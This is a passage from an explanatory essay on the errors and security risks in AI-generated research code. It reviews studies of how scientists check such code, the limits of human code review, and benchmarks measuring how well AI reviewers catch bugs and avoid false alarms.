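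Asking a second model is a weak defence, because all five models invented the same 104 names. Looking the name up on PyPI is not enough either. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names their detector flagged as suspicious, including `faiss` and `tabula`, did exist on PyPI, as low-quality packages with names like those of well-known projects. The installation instructions on a project's own website give the right name.

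In Python, the name used to import a package can differ from the name used to install it. For example, `import sklearn` loads the machine-learning package scikit-learn. Churilov found that 26 names on an earlier list of shared invented package names came from correct code of this kind. The risk arises when the import fails and the researcher, or an agent, installs whatever package has the name in the error message.

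### What is at stake in research

None of these studies sampled research code. The closest is *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026), in which three chatbots wrote short Python scripts for office workers. The scripts collected prices from web pages, sent emails to a list of people, and sorted files into folders. Claude Code then reviewed the nine scripts and reported five vulnerabilities in each. It had been told to list no more than five, so the total of 45 is weak evidence of how insecure the scripts were. No person checked the findings independently.

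But this situation is familiar in research, where such a script runs with all the permissions of the person who starts it, often on a shared drive, and nobody reviews it. One reported weakness was that scripts wrote sensitive file names to a readable log. In a hospital, a file name may include a patient's name, in which case anyone who can read the log can learn that the person is a patient, even if the file is encrypted.

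Code that works as intended can also leak patient data. LLMs often add a line that prints the first few rows of a table, a sensible way to check that a file has loaded correctly. Notebooks, which combine code and its results in one document, save those rows. If a researcher later publishes the notebook to make the analysis reproducible, the rows become public too. Researchers can prevent this by clearing the output before sharing the notebook, or by printing only column names and counts.

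**Credentials**, such as passwords and access keys, get out in much the same way. A generated script that connects to a database often has a place for the password, and the easiest thing to do is to type it in. The password is then in every copy of the script. If the laboratory uses version control, which keeps old versions of each file, it will remain there after somebody deletes the line. It is safer to keep the password outside the code and have the script read it from the computer's settings:

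```python
import os
password = os.environ["STUDY_DB_PASSWORD"]
```

A researcher who has shared a file containing a password should change the password, because deleting the file does not delete other copies of it.

**Loading files** can be risky because some formats can contain instructions as well as data. The best-known example in Python is pickle, which researchers use to save tables, fitted models and other objects. Opening a pickle file can run code that its creator put inside. This is fine for a file that the researcher made and stored safely, but not for one from a stranger's website. A reviewer can check a generated script for this risk by looking for `pickle.load` and `pandas.read_pickle`. Plain formats such as CSV are safer for exchanging tables, and the safetensors format is safer for the weights of a machine-learning model.

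Small conveniences in code can become security risks on **shared clusters**, the large computers that many research groups use together. If a script cannot open a file, one quick fix is to give everyone permission to read and change the folder. This may not matter on a laptop with one user, but on a cluster it can open the data to hundreds of people. A notebook server or dashboard without a password creates a similar risk, because other users may be able to connect to it and act with the researcher's permissions. A coding agent also has those permissions, so a mistaken command can delete a whole group's data unless the agent runs in a sandbox, which limits what it can reach.

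**Making a tool public** may be the most common way a harmless flaw becomes serious. The formula calculator with `eval` became dangerous this way. Bai and colleagues found nine cases in which the code's security depended on where it would run. In one, a setting let any website send requests to the program. In four others, the agent had left an unsafe setting unchanged, such as a debugging mode, which is useful during development but can show visitors the program's internal details.

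Research code often becomes public gradually. A student writes a script for one paper, a colleague adds a web page so that others can try the method, and a few years later strangers are uploading their own data. Because each change was small, nobody may have checked the code's security. The move from private to public use is a good time for someone who knows about security to review the code, even if it has worked for years.

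### When a flaw hardly matters

For many scripts, the rates above greatly overstate the danger. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that nearly all working programs had a flaw called log injection when the task made it possible. The program copies text from a user into its log without removing line breaks, so the user can add a false entry. This is a problem for a bank that relies on its logs to investigate fraud. But when a researcher runs a script alone on their own measurements, nobody else can forge an entry.

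Most flaws that require hostile input pose little risk in a script that runs offline, reads only files its author made, contains no secrets and will never have another user. Time is better spent checking such a script's results than securing it.

Working offline does not remove every risk. A malicious package runs its code when the researcher installs or imports it, and a malicious pickle file does so when the researcher loads it, so the attacker doesn't need to reach the computer. A script that can read patient records can also copy them into a log or output file that someone later shares.

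Some security flaws are also ordinary bugs. If a simulation in C reads past the end of an array, an attacker might be able to use the mistake to see private data. Without an attacker, the program may still use whatever number is next in memory and keep calculating, which can spoil the result without warning, even on a computer that has never been connected to a network.

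## Why do errors survive human review?

The most common way for researchers to check generated code is to run it. In the summer of 2025, O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers who program to describe one recent task for which they had used an AI tool, and how they had decided that the result was acceptable. The 506 accounts that they could classify, nearly all from the United States, mention these checks:

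| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a graph | 16.2% |
| Relied on intuition or knowledge of the field | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used unit tests or a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain its code | 2.8% |
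| Asked another person | 2.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an account could mention several checks. They are lower bounds, since someone who wrote only that they ran the code may well have looked at the numbers too. Most respondents were using chatbots rather than agents, which can write and run their own tests.

A successful run proves more for some tasks than for others. Users can see whether the lines on a graph got thicker, but they usually can't see whether a merge of two tables matched every row correctly. Data handling of this kind was the most common task, with 121 accounts, and in 26 of those, running the code was the only check mentioned.

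The figure for debugging was 31 out of 88. Researchers typically pasted in an error message and accepted the repair once the message disappeared. But a repair can make the message disappear by deleting the rows that caused it.

Respondents rated their confidence in evaluating the tool's output from 1 to 5. Their ratings were not reliably associated with which checks they described, or with how many (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Respondents tended to give higher ratings if they were more confident in the tool (0.33) or in doing the task without it (0.30).

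O'Brien and colleagues see two possible explanations. Short written answers may not record what people did in enough detail, or trust in the tool may partly replace checking. Either way, a colleague's assurance that they have checked the code is weak evidence unless they explain how they checked it.

Experienced programmers were more confident in their evaluations but described similar checks to beginners. People with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves, so they may have been using it for work they would struggle to check. Perry and colleagues also found that confidence was a poor guide to whether code was secure.

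### Errors that researchers missed

A survey can't show whether scientists' checks of AI-generated code worked. For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) interviewed 14 scientists at one US university and read chat logs that most of them shared. Most of the scientists were confident that they could spot bad code, but the logs contained several errors that they had missed.

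One scientist asked ChatGPT to turn the methods section of a paper into a program that would smooth a signal and then merge events that occurred close together. ChatGPT wrote about 40 lines that ran without an error, but the smoothing window was twice as long as it should have been, and a block with the comment "merge close bursts" didn't merge anything. The scientist accepted the program and noticed nothing unusual until O'Brien asked about it.

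Another scientist gave ChatGPT a camera-control script of about 250 lines and asked for a new feature. ChatGPT added the feature but removed the lines that turned the cameras on. The scientist discovered this the next day, after a night without recordings. This error was less dangerous than the smoothing error, because missing recordings are easier to notice than a badly smoothed signal, which still resembles a valid one.

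In the third case, a researcher had inherited an online experiment from a former employee, with two versions of its attention check. The researcher asked ChatGPT which version to use, and it recommended one for its style and error handling. But the choice also changed the experiment's procedure, because one version told participants to turn up the volume and try again, while the other didn't mention the volume and allowed up to two more attempts.

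All three cases involved at least 40 lines of code and a chatbot from 2024 or earlier. O'Brien wasn't looking for failures and couldn't estimate how common they were, but finding three in a small set of logs suggests they weren't rare.

Some of the scientists checked code by asking the LLM to explain it, and accepted the code if the explanation made sense. This check is circular because the explanation comes from the same source as the code and can contain the same mistake. The comment about merging bursts, for example, was a short explanation of the code, and it was wrong.

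Professional statisticians run into serious errors too. *Integrating large language models in biostatistical workflows for clinical and translational research* (Grambow, Desai and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of biostatisticians at two US medical schools in autumn 2024. Of the 41 LLM users who answered a question about errors, 29 had encountered wrong answers that could have had significant consequences if nobody had noticed. In one case, the LLM confused the exposure with the outcome when interpreting an odds ratio, which changes what the result means.

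The 29 people each met an error at least once, so the figure isn't an error rate. It covers errors in emails and meeting minutes as well as in code, and only a third of the biostatisticians who received the survey replied. Above all, the figure includes only errors that somebody caught.

The respondents who described how they caught errors all had something to compare the LLM's answer with, even if it was only their own idea of what the steps should be. Some knew the subject well enough to see that the answer was wrong. One noticed anomalies in the output from test data and traced them to the code. Another was preparing to explain some work to a collaborator and realised that several key steps were wrong or missing.

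### The arithmetic of length

Even a good reviewer will let errors through if a program is long enough. Suppose that each line is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that a program of *n* lines contains at least one error is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose also that *p* is 0.002, or one wrong line in 500, and that a reviewer catches 70% of errors. Each line then has a probability of 0.002 × 0.3 = 0.0006 of containing an error that survives the review. The rates are invented, but they show the effect of length:

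| Lines | Programs with an error before review | Programs with an error after review |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 3% |
| 500 | 63% | 26% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 70% |

The reviewer catches 70% of the errors in every row. To make a 500-line program as safe as the reviewed 50-line script, the reviewer would have to catch 97%.

Real errors aren't independent, so the figures in the table may be too high or too low. One misunderstanding often produces several wrong lines. If wrong lines always came in groups of five, with the same number overall, only about 18% of the 500-line programs would contain an error before review. Each of those programs would have at least five wrong lines, but the reviewer would have five chances to notice each misunderstanding.

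Some lines of code are also riskier than others. A line that loads a standard package is rarely wrong, but one that selects which patients to include often involves a judgement. A long program of mostly routine lines can therefore be safer than a short one with many such judgements.

Other errors lie in the relationship between two lines that are each correct on their own. A 50-line script has 1,225 pairs of lines, and a 500-line program has 124,750, about a hundred times as many. Most pairs are unrelated, but the number of such errors can still grow faster than the number of lines.

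The reviewer's recall (the share of errors found) probably isn't constant either. One respondent told O'Brien and colleagues about reading less of the code as it got longer and relying more on running it. If recall fell from 70% to 40% for the 500-line programs, 45% of those programs would still contain an error after review.

### How fast people can review

A recall of 70% is a generous assumption for a scientist working alone. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) traces software review back to the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976. Fagan reported that these inspections could find most errors before testing began, and up to 80% in some cases. They involved a trained moderator, written checklists and a meeting, and the code could not pass until the team had verified every correction.

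The usual advice on pace comes from a study of lighter reviews at Cisco that ended in May 2006. According to a summary in CM Crossroads, 50 developers spent ten months reviewing every change to the company's teleconferencing software, in 2,500 reviews that covered 3.2 million lines. Reviewers found fewer defects per line when they had more lines to review. This led to the rule that nobody should review more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, and to the claim that reviewing that many lines over 60 to 90 minutes would find 70% to 90% of the defects.

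The data can't support such a precise promise. Conley explains in a blog post about the study that the researchers counted defects by reading the discussions in 300 of the reviews. They defined a defect as any change to the code that wouldn't have happened without the review, which, as with CodeRabbit's issues, includes matters of style. Counting what reviewers found also can't show how much they missed. Large changes may actually have fewer defects per line, for instance because they contain more routine code. Reviewers also differed widely in how long they took to review the same code, so there is no single correct speed.

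Newer and larger studies also show that reviewers spread their attention thinly over big changes. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) analysed 330,000 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that a given file would receive any comment fell by about 8.7%. A file with a 50% chance of a comment would have about a 29% chance if the pull request had ten more files.

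A review comment is only a rough sign of attention, since a reviewer can read a file carefully and have nothing to say. The same study found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Perhaps the comments didn't prevent bugs, or perhaps reviewers commented most on the riskiest files.

Errors may survive review partly because of what reviewers comment on. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites studies of industrial, student and open-source reviews in which most improvements made code easier to understand or change, without affecting what it did. Such comments do little to help a researcher who needs to know whether a coefficient is right.

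All of this evidence concerns professional software, and most of it concerns code that people wrote. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied 33,707 pull requests by coding agents. Larger pull requests received more reviews and comments, with a correlation of about 0.6. But projects merged 28.3% of all the pull requests within about a minute, and these typically changed 68 lines.

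Nobody can read 68 lines carefully in a minute. But the paper's figures imply that nearly all the instant merges came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, whose users may have looked at the changes before they opened the pull request.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects arguments from programmers who expect the volume of generated code to do lasting damage. One concern is that people who review too much code too quickly learn less from it and so become worse reviewers. This is plausible, but it is based on opinion rather than measurement.

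### What reviewers look at

Reviewers might make up for some of these problems by reading AI-written code more carefully. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this by tracking the eye movements of 32 software practitioners with an average of seven years' experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file.

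People wrote all of the code before ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot came out. In two of the four files, the researchers labelled certain passages as the work of a fictional LLM tool and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage carried the label for some participants but not for others, so any difference in how they judged the same code had to come from the label.

Participants spent longer looking at labelled code. The label added about 5 seconds to the usual 15 for one six-line passage, and 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex passage of 25 lines. This implies that they spent only about 25 seconds on the longer passage when it had no label, or one second per line. The label made little difference for very short passages.

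Khojah and colleagues also measured how far the eyes jumped from one point to the next, because people make shorter jumps when they read closely. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. They spent more time on it, but their jumps were just as long as in the rest of the code, so they were not reading it in finer detail.

The researchers planted faults in all four files but didn't measure whether anyone found them, and they told the participants that nobody would assess their performance. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra seconds helped people find the faults. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. But people may also keep looking at a line because they have already noticed something wrong with it.

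Besides identifying who wrote the code, the label highlighted the passage and showed a prompt, which 14 participants said they had used in their review. Some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, which is sensible whoever wrote the code.

In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said they had judged all the code by the same criteria. The other 12 had changed what they looked for depending on how much they trusted LLMs. Those with less trust checked the logic, while those with more trust expected the logic to be sound and concentrated on readability and style. That is the wrong priority in research, because a silent error is usually a logic error in code that reads well.

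Khojah and colleagues also mention an experiment by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers who believed a machine had written a change looked less at the code and more at its tests. That may be reasonable in a project with good tests, but most research scripts have none.

### Why careful readers miss errors

Several features of generated code and how people use it make errors hard to see, even for someone who reads every line. The length of the code can't be the whole explanation, since one scientist in O'Brien's interviews missed two errors in about 40 lines.

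Reviewers can miss errors in LLM-written code because it often lacks the usual signs of carelessness. A student's hurried script often has inconsistent variable names and may contain old lines that no longer do anything, so a supervisor knows to look more closely. An LLM can produce tidy code with helpful comments whether or not the calculation is right. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in large changes by agents, which present risky and safe parts with equal confidence. When 17 practitioners in the study voted on the most dangerous problems with reviewing such changes, 12 of the 17 votes went to problems of trust.

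People miss many errors in fluent AI output. O'Brien cites a study by Kabir and colleagues in which programmers with moderate experience read ChatGPT's answers to programming questions and missed the incorrect parts in 39% of answers. That study used an early chatbot, and the answers contained explanations as well as code. The study also didn't isolate the effect of fluency, which would require showing people the same error in tidy and untidy code.

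A missing step is hard to spot when reading a script line by line, because every line can be correct even if the script never removes duplicate patients. Other examples are the missing camera commands and the missing term for defect repair in the tritium simulation that Bhave and colleagues described. To notice the gap, a reader needs a list of the necessary steps from somewhere other than the code.

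When an LLM edits an existing script, comparing the old and new versions will at least reveal any deleted lines. The scientist with the cameras hadn't done this, and later stopped giving ChatGPT the whole script at once. The evidence that people overlook missing steps in generated code comes from individual cases like these. None of the experiments here compared how often people notice missing lines with how often they notice wrong ones.

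Distant parts of a program can conflict even if each part looks right. One line near the top may record missing ages as 99, and another line 300 lines later may average all the ages. A reader has to remember the first line to see that the second is wrong. Some participants in the eye-tracking study expected AI-written code to have faults like this, in how the pieces fit together rather than in the pieces themselves.

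LLMs can also introduce errors when they reorganise code. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) describes an incident in which an LLM changed `break` to `continue` while moving a block of code from one file to another. In a loop, `break` ends the loop, while `continue` skips to the next round. The program looped endlessly and the system crashed.

flyingpenguin's *Let AI Dangle* quotes sketch.dev's explanation that its human reviewers missed a faulty edit because it was small and sat within a larger code move. Review software typically shows moved code as deleted lines in one place and new lines in another, so a single changed word is easy to overlook among otherwise identical lines. The company added that similar errors had caught its staff out long before LLMs.

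The crash made this error easy to discover. In a script that reads measurements from an instrument, the same change could cause no error message. With `break`, the script might stop at the first damaged record, and with `continue` it would skip that record and read the rest. Both versions would finish normally but read different amounts of data.

**The reviewer didn't plan the code.** A scientist who writes a filter has to decide what to do with patients who have no follow-up visit, and may remember that decision when the results look odd. Someone who only reads the finished filter may not realise a decision was made. If a colleague wrote the code, the reader can ask about it, but Heander and colleagues point out that an LLM's explanation of its reasons may be made up afterwards.

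The evidence that reviewers' expertise matters is indirect. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites research on human-written software in which parts of a program had more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in that code. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment in which beginners had trouble understanding LLM-generated code even when it was correct. The experiment doesn't show that they would have made fewer mistakes by writing the code themselves.

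**Over-reliance on automated aids**, also called automation bias, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Of all these explanations, it has the most experimental support, though much of that comes from decision aids rather than code. O'Brien and colleagues summarise several such experiments. When an AI explained its advice, people could become more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. People also relied on an AI more when its answer took more effort to check, which suggests that they are more likely to trust long programs, where trust is most risky. Making people work on the problem before they saw the AI's answer reduced over-reliance, but this approach took more effort.

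Some direct evidence also comes from studies of generated code. O'Brien describes an experiment with 24 users of GitHub Copilot in which the researchers saw eight cases of someone accepting its code without trying to check it. In a study of a tool that turned plain language into spreadsheet calculations, one user accepted a summary table because it had the right shape, although its numbers were wrong.

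These observations show that people accept AI output without enough checking. Ordinary haste could explain some of these cases, since the observations don't show that people would have checked a colleague's code more carefully. AI-written reviews may not solve the problem either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which such reviews led experts to find more minor issues but didn't increase the number of serious ones they found.

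### Reviewers who are harder on AI code

Many professional programmers say that they are more suspicious of AI-written code than of other people's. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. They asked how likely the practitioners would be to accept a change that had passed its automated tests without asking for further explanation. The shares who answered "likely" or "very likely" depended on the type of change and on who had written it:

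| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| New tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganised code that should behave as before | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Faster code | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap was largest for reorganised code, the type of change that caused the crash at sketch.dev. Suspicion is sensible here because reorganising code is supposed to leave everything important unchanged, and the existing tests may not check all of it. The gap was small for security-sensitive code, mainly because few people would accept a change to it from anybody without an explanation.

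Of the 200 respondents who gave a substantive answer about how their reviewing had changed, 125 mentioned more active checks, such as running the code themselves or looking at unusual cases. Some had stopped trusting generated tests, which can make a program look well tested without checking anything important.

These are statements about what people would do, and Rahman and colleagues call the gaps upper bounds on the effect of AI authorship. The question about AI-written changes always came second, and it asked specifically about an additional explanation from a human. That wording could have prompted stricter answers.

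Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Reviewers may have been stricter with the AI-written code, or it may have needed more corrections. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study that found that many AI-written pull requests received no review, and that automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing on the rest. Errors can therefore survive in changes that no person has read, even if reviewers are strict about the changes they do read.

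It is unclear how much of this suspicion carries over to research. The surveyed practitioners were mostly judging changes that other people had submitted, which they could refuse or send back with questions. A scientist who asks an LLM for a script wants the result and is also the script's only reviewer.

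## Can AI reviewers find the errors?

A researcher with no colleague to read a script can ask an LLM to read it. The simplest way is to paste the code into a chat and ask what is wrong with it. A review agent starts instead from the author's description of a change and a diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes. The agent looks through the project's history, opens the files that the new code uses or affects, and searches for other places that call the same functions. It can also run the code. It then lists its findings, with the most serious first, and explains each one.

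The order of a review agent's findings matters because people stop reading partway through the list. Benchmarks for these agents therefore often report recall@*k*. If every task contains one known bug, recall@5 is the share of tasks in which one of the agent's first five findings describes that bug.

### Recall on real bugs

Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University built the benchmark CRBugBench from bugs that developers had found and fixed, and report the results in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* The title refers to a factory that needs no lights because nobody works there. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large private code bases at one company.

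In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the change was merged, while in the other half, reviewers missed the bug and somebody fixed it later. To trace a later fix back to its cause, the researchers ran `git blame`, which shows the change that last touched each line, on the lines that the fix altered. They then chose the pull request responsible for the largest share of those lines. This method can pick the wrong change, because the last change to a line may only have tidied it, so the researchers used an LLM to screen the matches. They checked a sample of 40 bugs by hand and judged 37 valid.

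Each agent received the project as it stood before the change, without any later history, and nobody told it there was a bug. Three LLMs then decided by majority vote whether a finding described the known bug.

Claude Opus 5 did best, with a recall@5 of 71.9%. Five months earlier, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 47.7%. An Opus 5 review cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes. Its recall depended on how many findings counted and on when people had found the bug:

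| | First finding | First five | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs that reviewers caught before merging | 48.3% | 79.6% | 86.0% |
| Bugs that people found after merging | 36.2% | 64.2% | 68.6% |

The second row is more useful to someone who has already read the code, because the project's own reviewers had missed these bugs. The agent found 64.2% of them, which makes it a valuable second reader. However, the benchmark includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, so it excludes errors that stayed silent.

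The paper also reports that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together caught 82.1%. These figures follow from the design, because people caught half of the bugs by definition, and adding 64.2% of the other half gives 82.1%. Neither figure measures how well a person would do given the same task and ten minutes.

The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 reported about six findings per review, and at most a few of them concerned the known bug. The rest could be other real problems or false alarms.

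### Which bugs agents miss

On the private code, recall fell by up to 25.5%. One reason is that only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones. Finding the others required knowledge of the wider project or a test run. But this difference accounted for only about a fifth of the drop. The researchers suspect that the private projects also required specialised knowledge that the models lacked. The models may also have seen some of the open-source projects during training, perhaps including the fixes. A laboratory's unpublished analysis code is more like the private code, so the open-source figures probably overstate the recall to expect there.

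The researchers also estimated how features of a change or bug affected the odds that an agent would find the bug. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds double. The last column converts each ratio into what would happen to a bug that an agent otherwise had a 50% chance of finding:

| Feature | Odds ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the diff | 2.62 | 72% |
| The bug is severe | 1.91 | 66% |
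| The change is much larger (by one standard deviation) | 0.59 | 37% |
| The change is a bug fix instead of a new feature | 0.52 | 34% |
| The bug affects ease of use instead of function | 0.45 | 31% |

Changes that mixed several kinds of file were also harder to review. The programming language made no clear difference. Project size also made no clear difference once the researchers had controlled for the size of the change. These are associations, so splitting a large change in two might help less than the table implies.

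The result for bug fixes should concern anyone who has one agent repair a script and another review the repair. The researchers guess that the reviewing agent focuses on whether the fix works and looks less closely at what else it breaks.

Agents usually looked in the right file but often missed the bug. Across the six strongest models, they opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and reported some problem in it in 80.2%, but identified the bug itself in only 56.2%. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both described the intended behaviour, which the code did not implement. The comment "merge close bursts" that misled one of O'Brien's scientists could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way.

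Running the code would expose some of these mismatches, but agents rarely ran it. Reading and searching took up 75% of their steps, and running code only 8%. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often, in 9.7% of its steps, which sometimes helped. While reviewing a change to yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on examples, and found that the code extracted an ID from only two of nine livestream pages. A script that collects research data from websites can lose most of its sample in the same way, and someone who only reads the code may not notice, so it is worth telling a review agent to run the script on a small sample.

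### Why another benchmark found only a third

A month after CRBugBench, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) reported much worse results in *CR-Bench-v2*. They tested nine systems on 174 bugs from 11 open-source Python projects, and the best two found about 33%.

The choice of bugs explains part of the gap. All 174 were found after merging, so the fair comparison is with Opus 5's 64.2% rather than its overall 71.9%. Much of the rest probably comes from the models, since Pereira and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and two smaller open-weight models, all weaker than Opus 5.

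GPT-5-mini found 33.4% of the post-merge bugs in CRBugBench, and its better version found 33.7% in CR-Bench-v2. The two tests differ in too many ways for such a close match to mean much, but it suggests that they are about equally hard for this model.

Pereira and colleagues found that every model caught more bugs when it criticised and revised its own review than when it wrote its comments in one go from a single request containing the diff. GPT-5-mini gained about ten percentage points. A researcher who pastes a script into a chat and asks once is using something close to the single-request method.

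The ninth system was Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google. Judges considered 78.0% of its comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Useful comments are therefore poor evidence that a reviewer would have noticed a serious error.

### False alarms

A useful reviewer must accept correct code as well as catch bugs, since one that rejected everything would never miss a bug. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often LLMs reject correct code. They paired a correct program with a faulty one for each of more than 700 short programming tasks, then asked five LLMs, which could not run any code, whether each program met its task description.

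Asking GPT-4o to do more when it reviewed a program made it stricter but no better at telling correct programs from faulty ones. When it only had to answer yes or no, it rejected 26.2% of the correct programs from HumanEval. That rose to 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and to 73.2% when it had to supply a corrected version of anything it rejected. Over the same three prompts, the share of faulty programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero.

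Suppose a researcher has 100 scripts, of which 10 are wrong, and an AI reviewer that catches all 10 but also rejects 73.2% of correct code. The reviewer would reject 76 scripts, 66 of which are correct. A researcher who checked the first few rejections and found no errors would soon ignore the rest.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted less, from 26.2% to 36.0% on the same programs, but on another set of tasks it rejected more than half of the correct programs with every prompt. In nearly half of the mistaken rejections across all five models, the model claimed there was a logic error, usually without giving an input that would show it. In another 14%, it claimed that the program broke a requirement that wasn't in the description. HumanEval is known to include a few incorrect reference solutions, so some rejections may have been justified, but there are far too few of these solutions to explain such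 high rates.

These models are old, and a ban on running code severely limits a reviewer. Newer models that can run code raise fewer false alarms but tend to miss real errors.

### Wrong patches that look right

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models from this autumn review 90 patches (proposed fixes) that coding agents had written for Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct, judged by stronger tests and a later check of every label. The reviewers could read the whole project and write and run their own tests, but had no internet access.

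Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers:

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| | Medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| | High | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| | Medium | 60% | 9% | $0.027 |
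| | High | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| | Medium | 64% | 20% | $0.004 |
| | High | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

More effort helped, although for Opus nearly all the gain came between low and medium. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without any reasoning, and 6 of them were wrong. Even at the best setting, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

Approval from an AI reviewer raises confidence in a patch only a little. Shen and colleagues calculate that if 83.3% of incoming patches are correct, 90.9% of those that Opus accepts at medium effort are correct.

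The 45% may overstate the problem. An LLM that compared the tests with the original bug reports judged that in 32 of the 55 cases, the report didn't ask for the behaviour that the patch got wrong. Accepting such a patch can be reasonable. Without those 32 cases, Opus at high effort accepted 8 of 23, or 35%, but 23 cases are too few to establish a rate. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that lets an AI reviewer decide which changes to accept. Their conclusion that no setting makes the reviewer a strong safeguard against faulty patches does little to promote that software.

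Across all models and settings, the AI reviewers accepted a wrong patch 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, the comments described the behaviour that made the patch wrong but treated it as unimportant. A researcher who reads only the verdict would miss this information, even though researchers are often better placed than the model to decide whether, say, the treatment of missing values matters.

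Of the 232 patch rejections, 216 included something to check, either a specific input with its result or a command that the model had run. Most of the 27 false alarms also pointed to a real flaw, but the official fix had the same flaw. These rejections are a big improvement on the vague claims of faulty logic that Jin and Chen recorded.

Familiarity with the code didn't seem to help. Given only a bug report, Opus 5.5 could reproduce 67% of the lines in the official fix that weren't in the report, so it had presumably seen many of these fixes in training. At every effort setting, it accepted more wrong patches for bugs where it had memorized the whole fix than for those where it had memorized part of it. Perhaps it compared the patch with the memorized fix and stopped checking once the two looked alike, though the patches for those bugs may simply have been harder to judge.

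### How AI comments affect expert reviewers

AI reviews could also help by directing a person's attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this with 29 participants who had worked as professional developers. The researchers planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to wrong results, in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines. Participants reviewed some programs alone and others starting from a GPT-4 review.

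The median participant found 50% of the planted problems, with or without the AI review. Those who had the review reported more problems in total, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7, but the extra ones were mostly minor. GPT-4's own reviews had covered 42% of the planted problems, so participants who were given them found few more. They also tended to comment on the same lines as the AI, while people who worked alone looked in more varied places. One bug that GPT-4 missed converted numbers to base 8 instead of the intended hexadecimal (base 16).

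In a third condition, Tufano and colleagues gave participants a review that listed every planted problem and presented it as AI-generated. Participants kept nearly all of its comments. They evidently trusted a good review, so the poor result with GPT-4 came largely from the problems its review missed. Even the complete review saved no time, because participants still had to check each comment against the code.

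The experiment had only 24 reviews in each condition. It estimated that the AI had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted problem, but the margin of error includes both a halving and a doubling of those odds. Most of the planted problems concerned how easy the code was to maintain. A current model would leave out much less than GPT-4 did.

The effect on attention could persist after these limits are gone, because a reviewer who starts from an AI's list has less reason to look elsewhere. Tufano and colleagues suggest that people write their own review before seeing the AI's. This takes no extra work and keeps the AI's mistakes from influencing the person's own reading.

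### AI reviewers and the code behind papers

All of these experiments used ordinary software. The best evidence from research comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents could open the authors' code, which was available for 74% of the papers.

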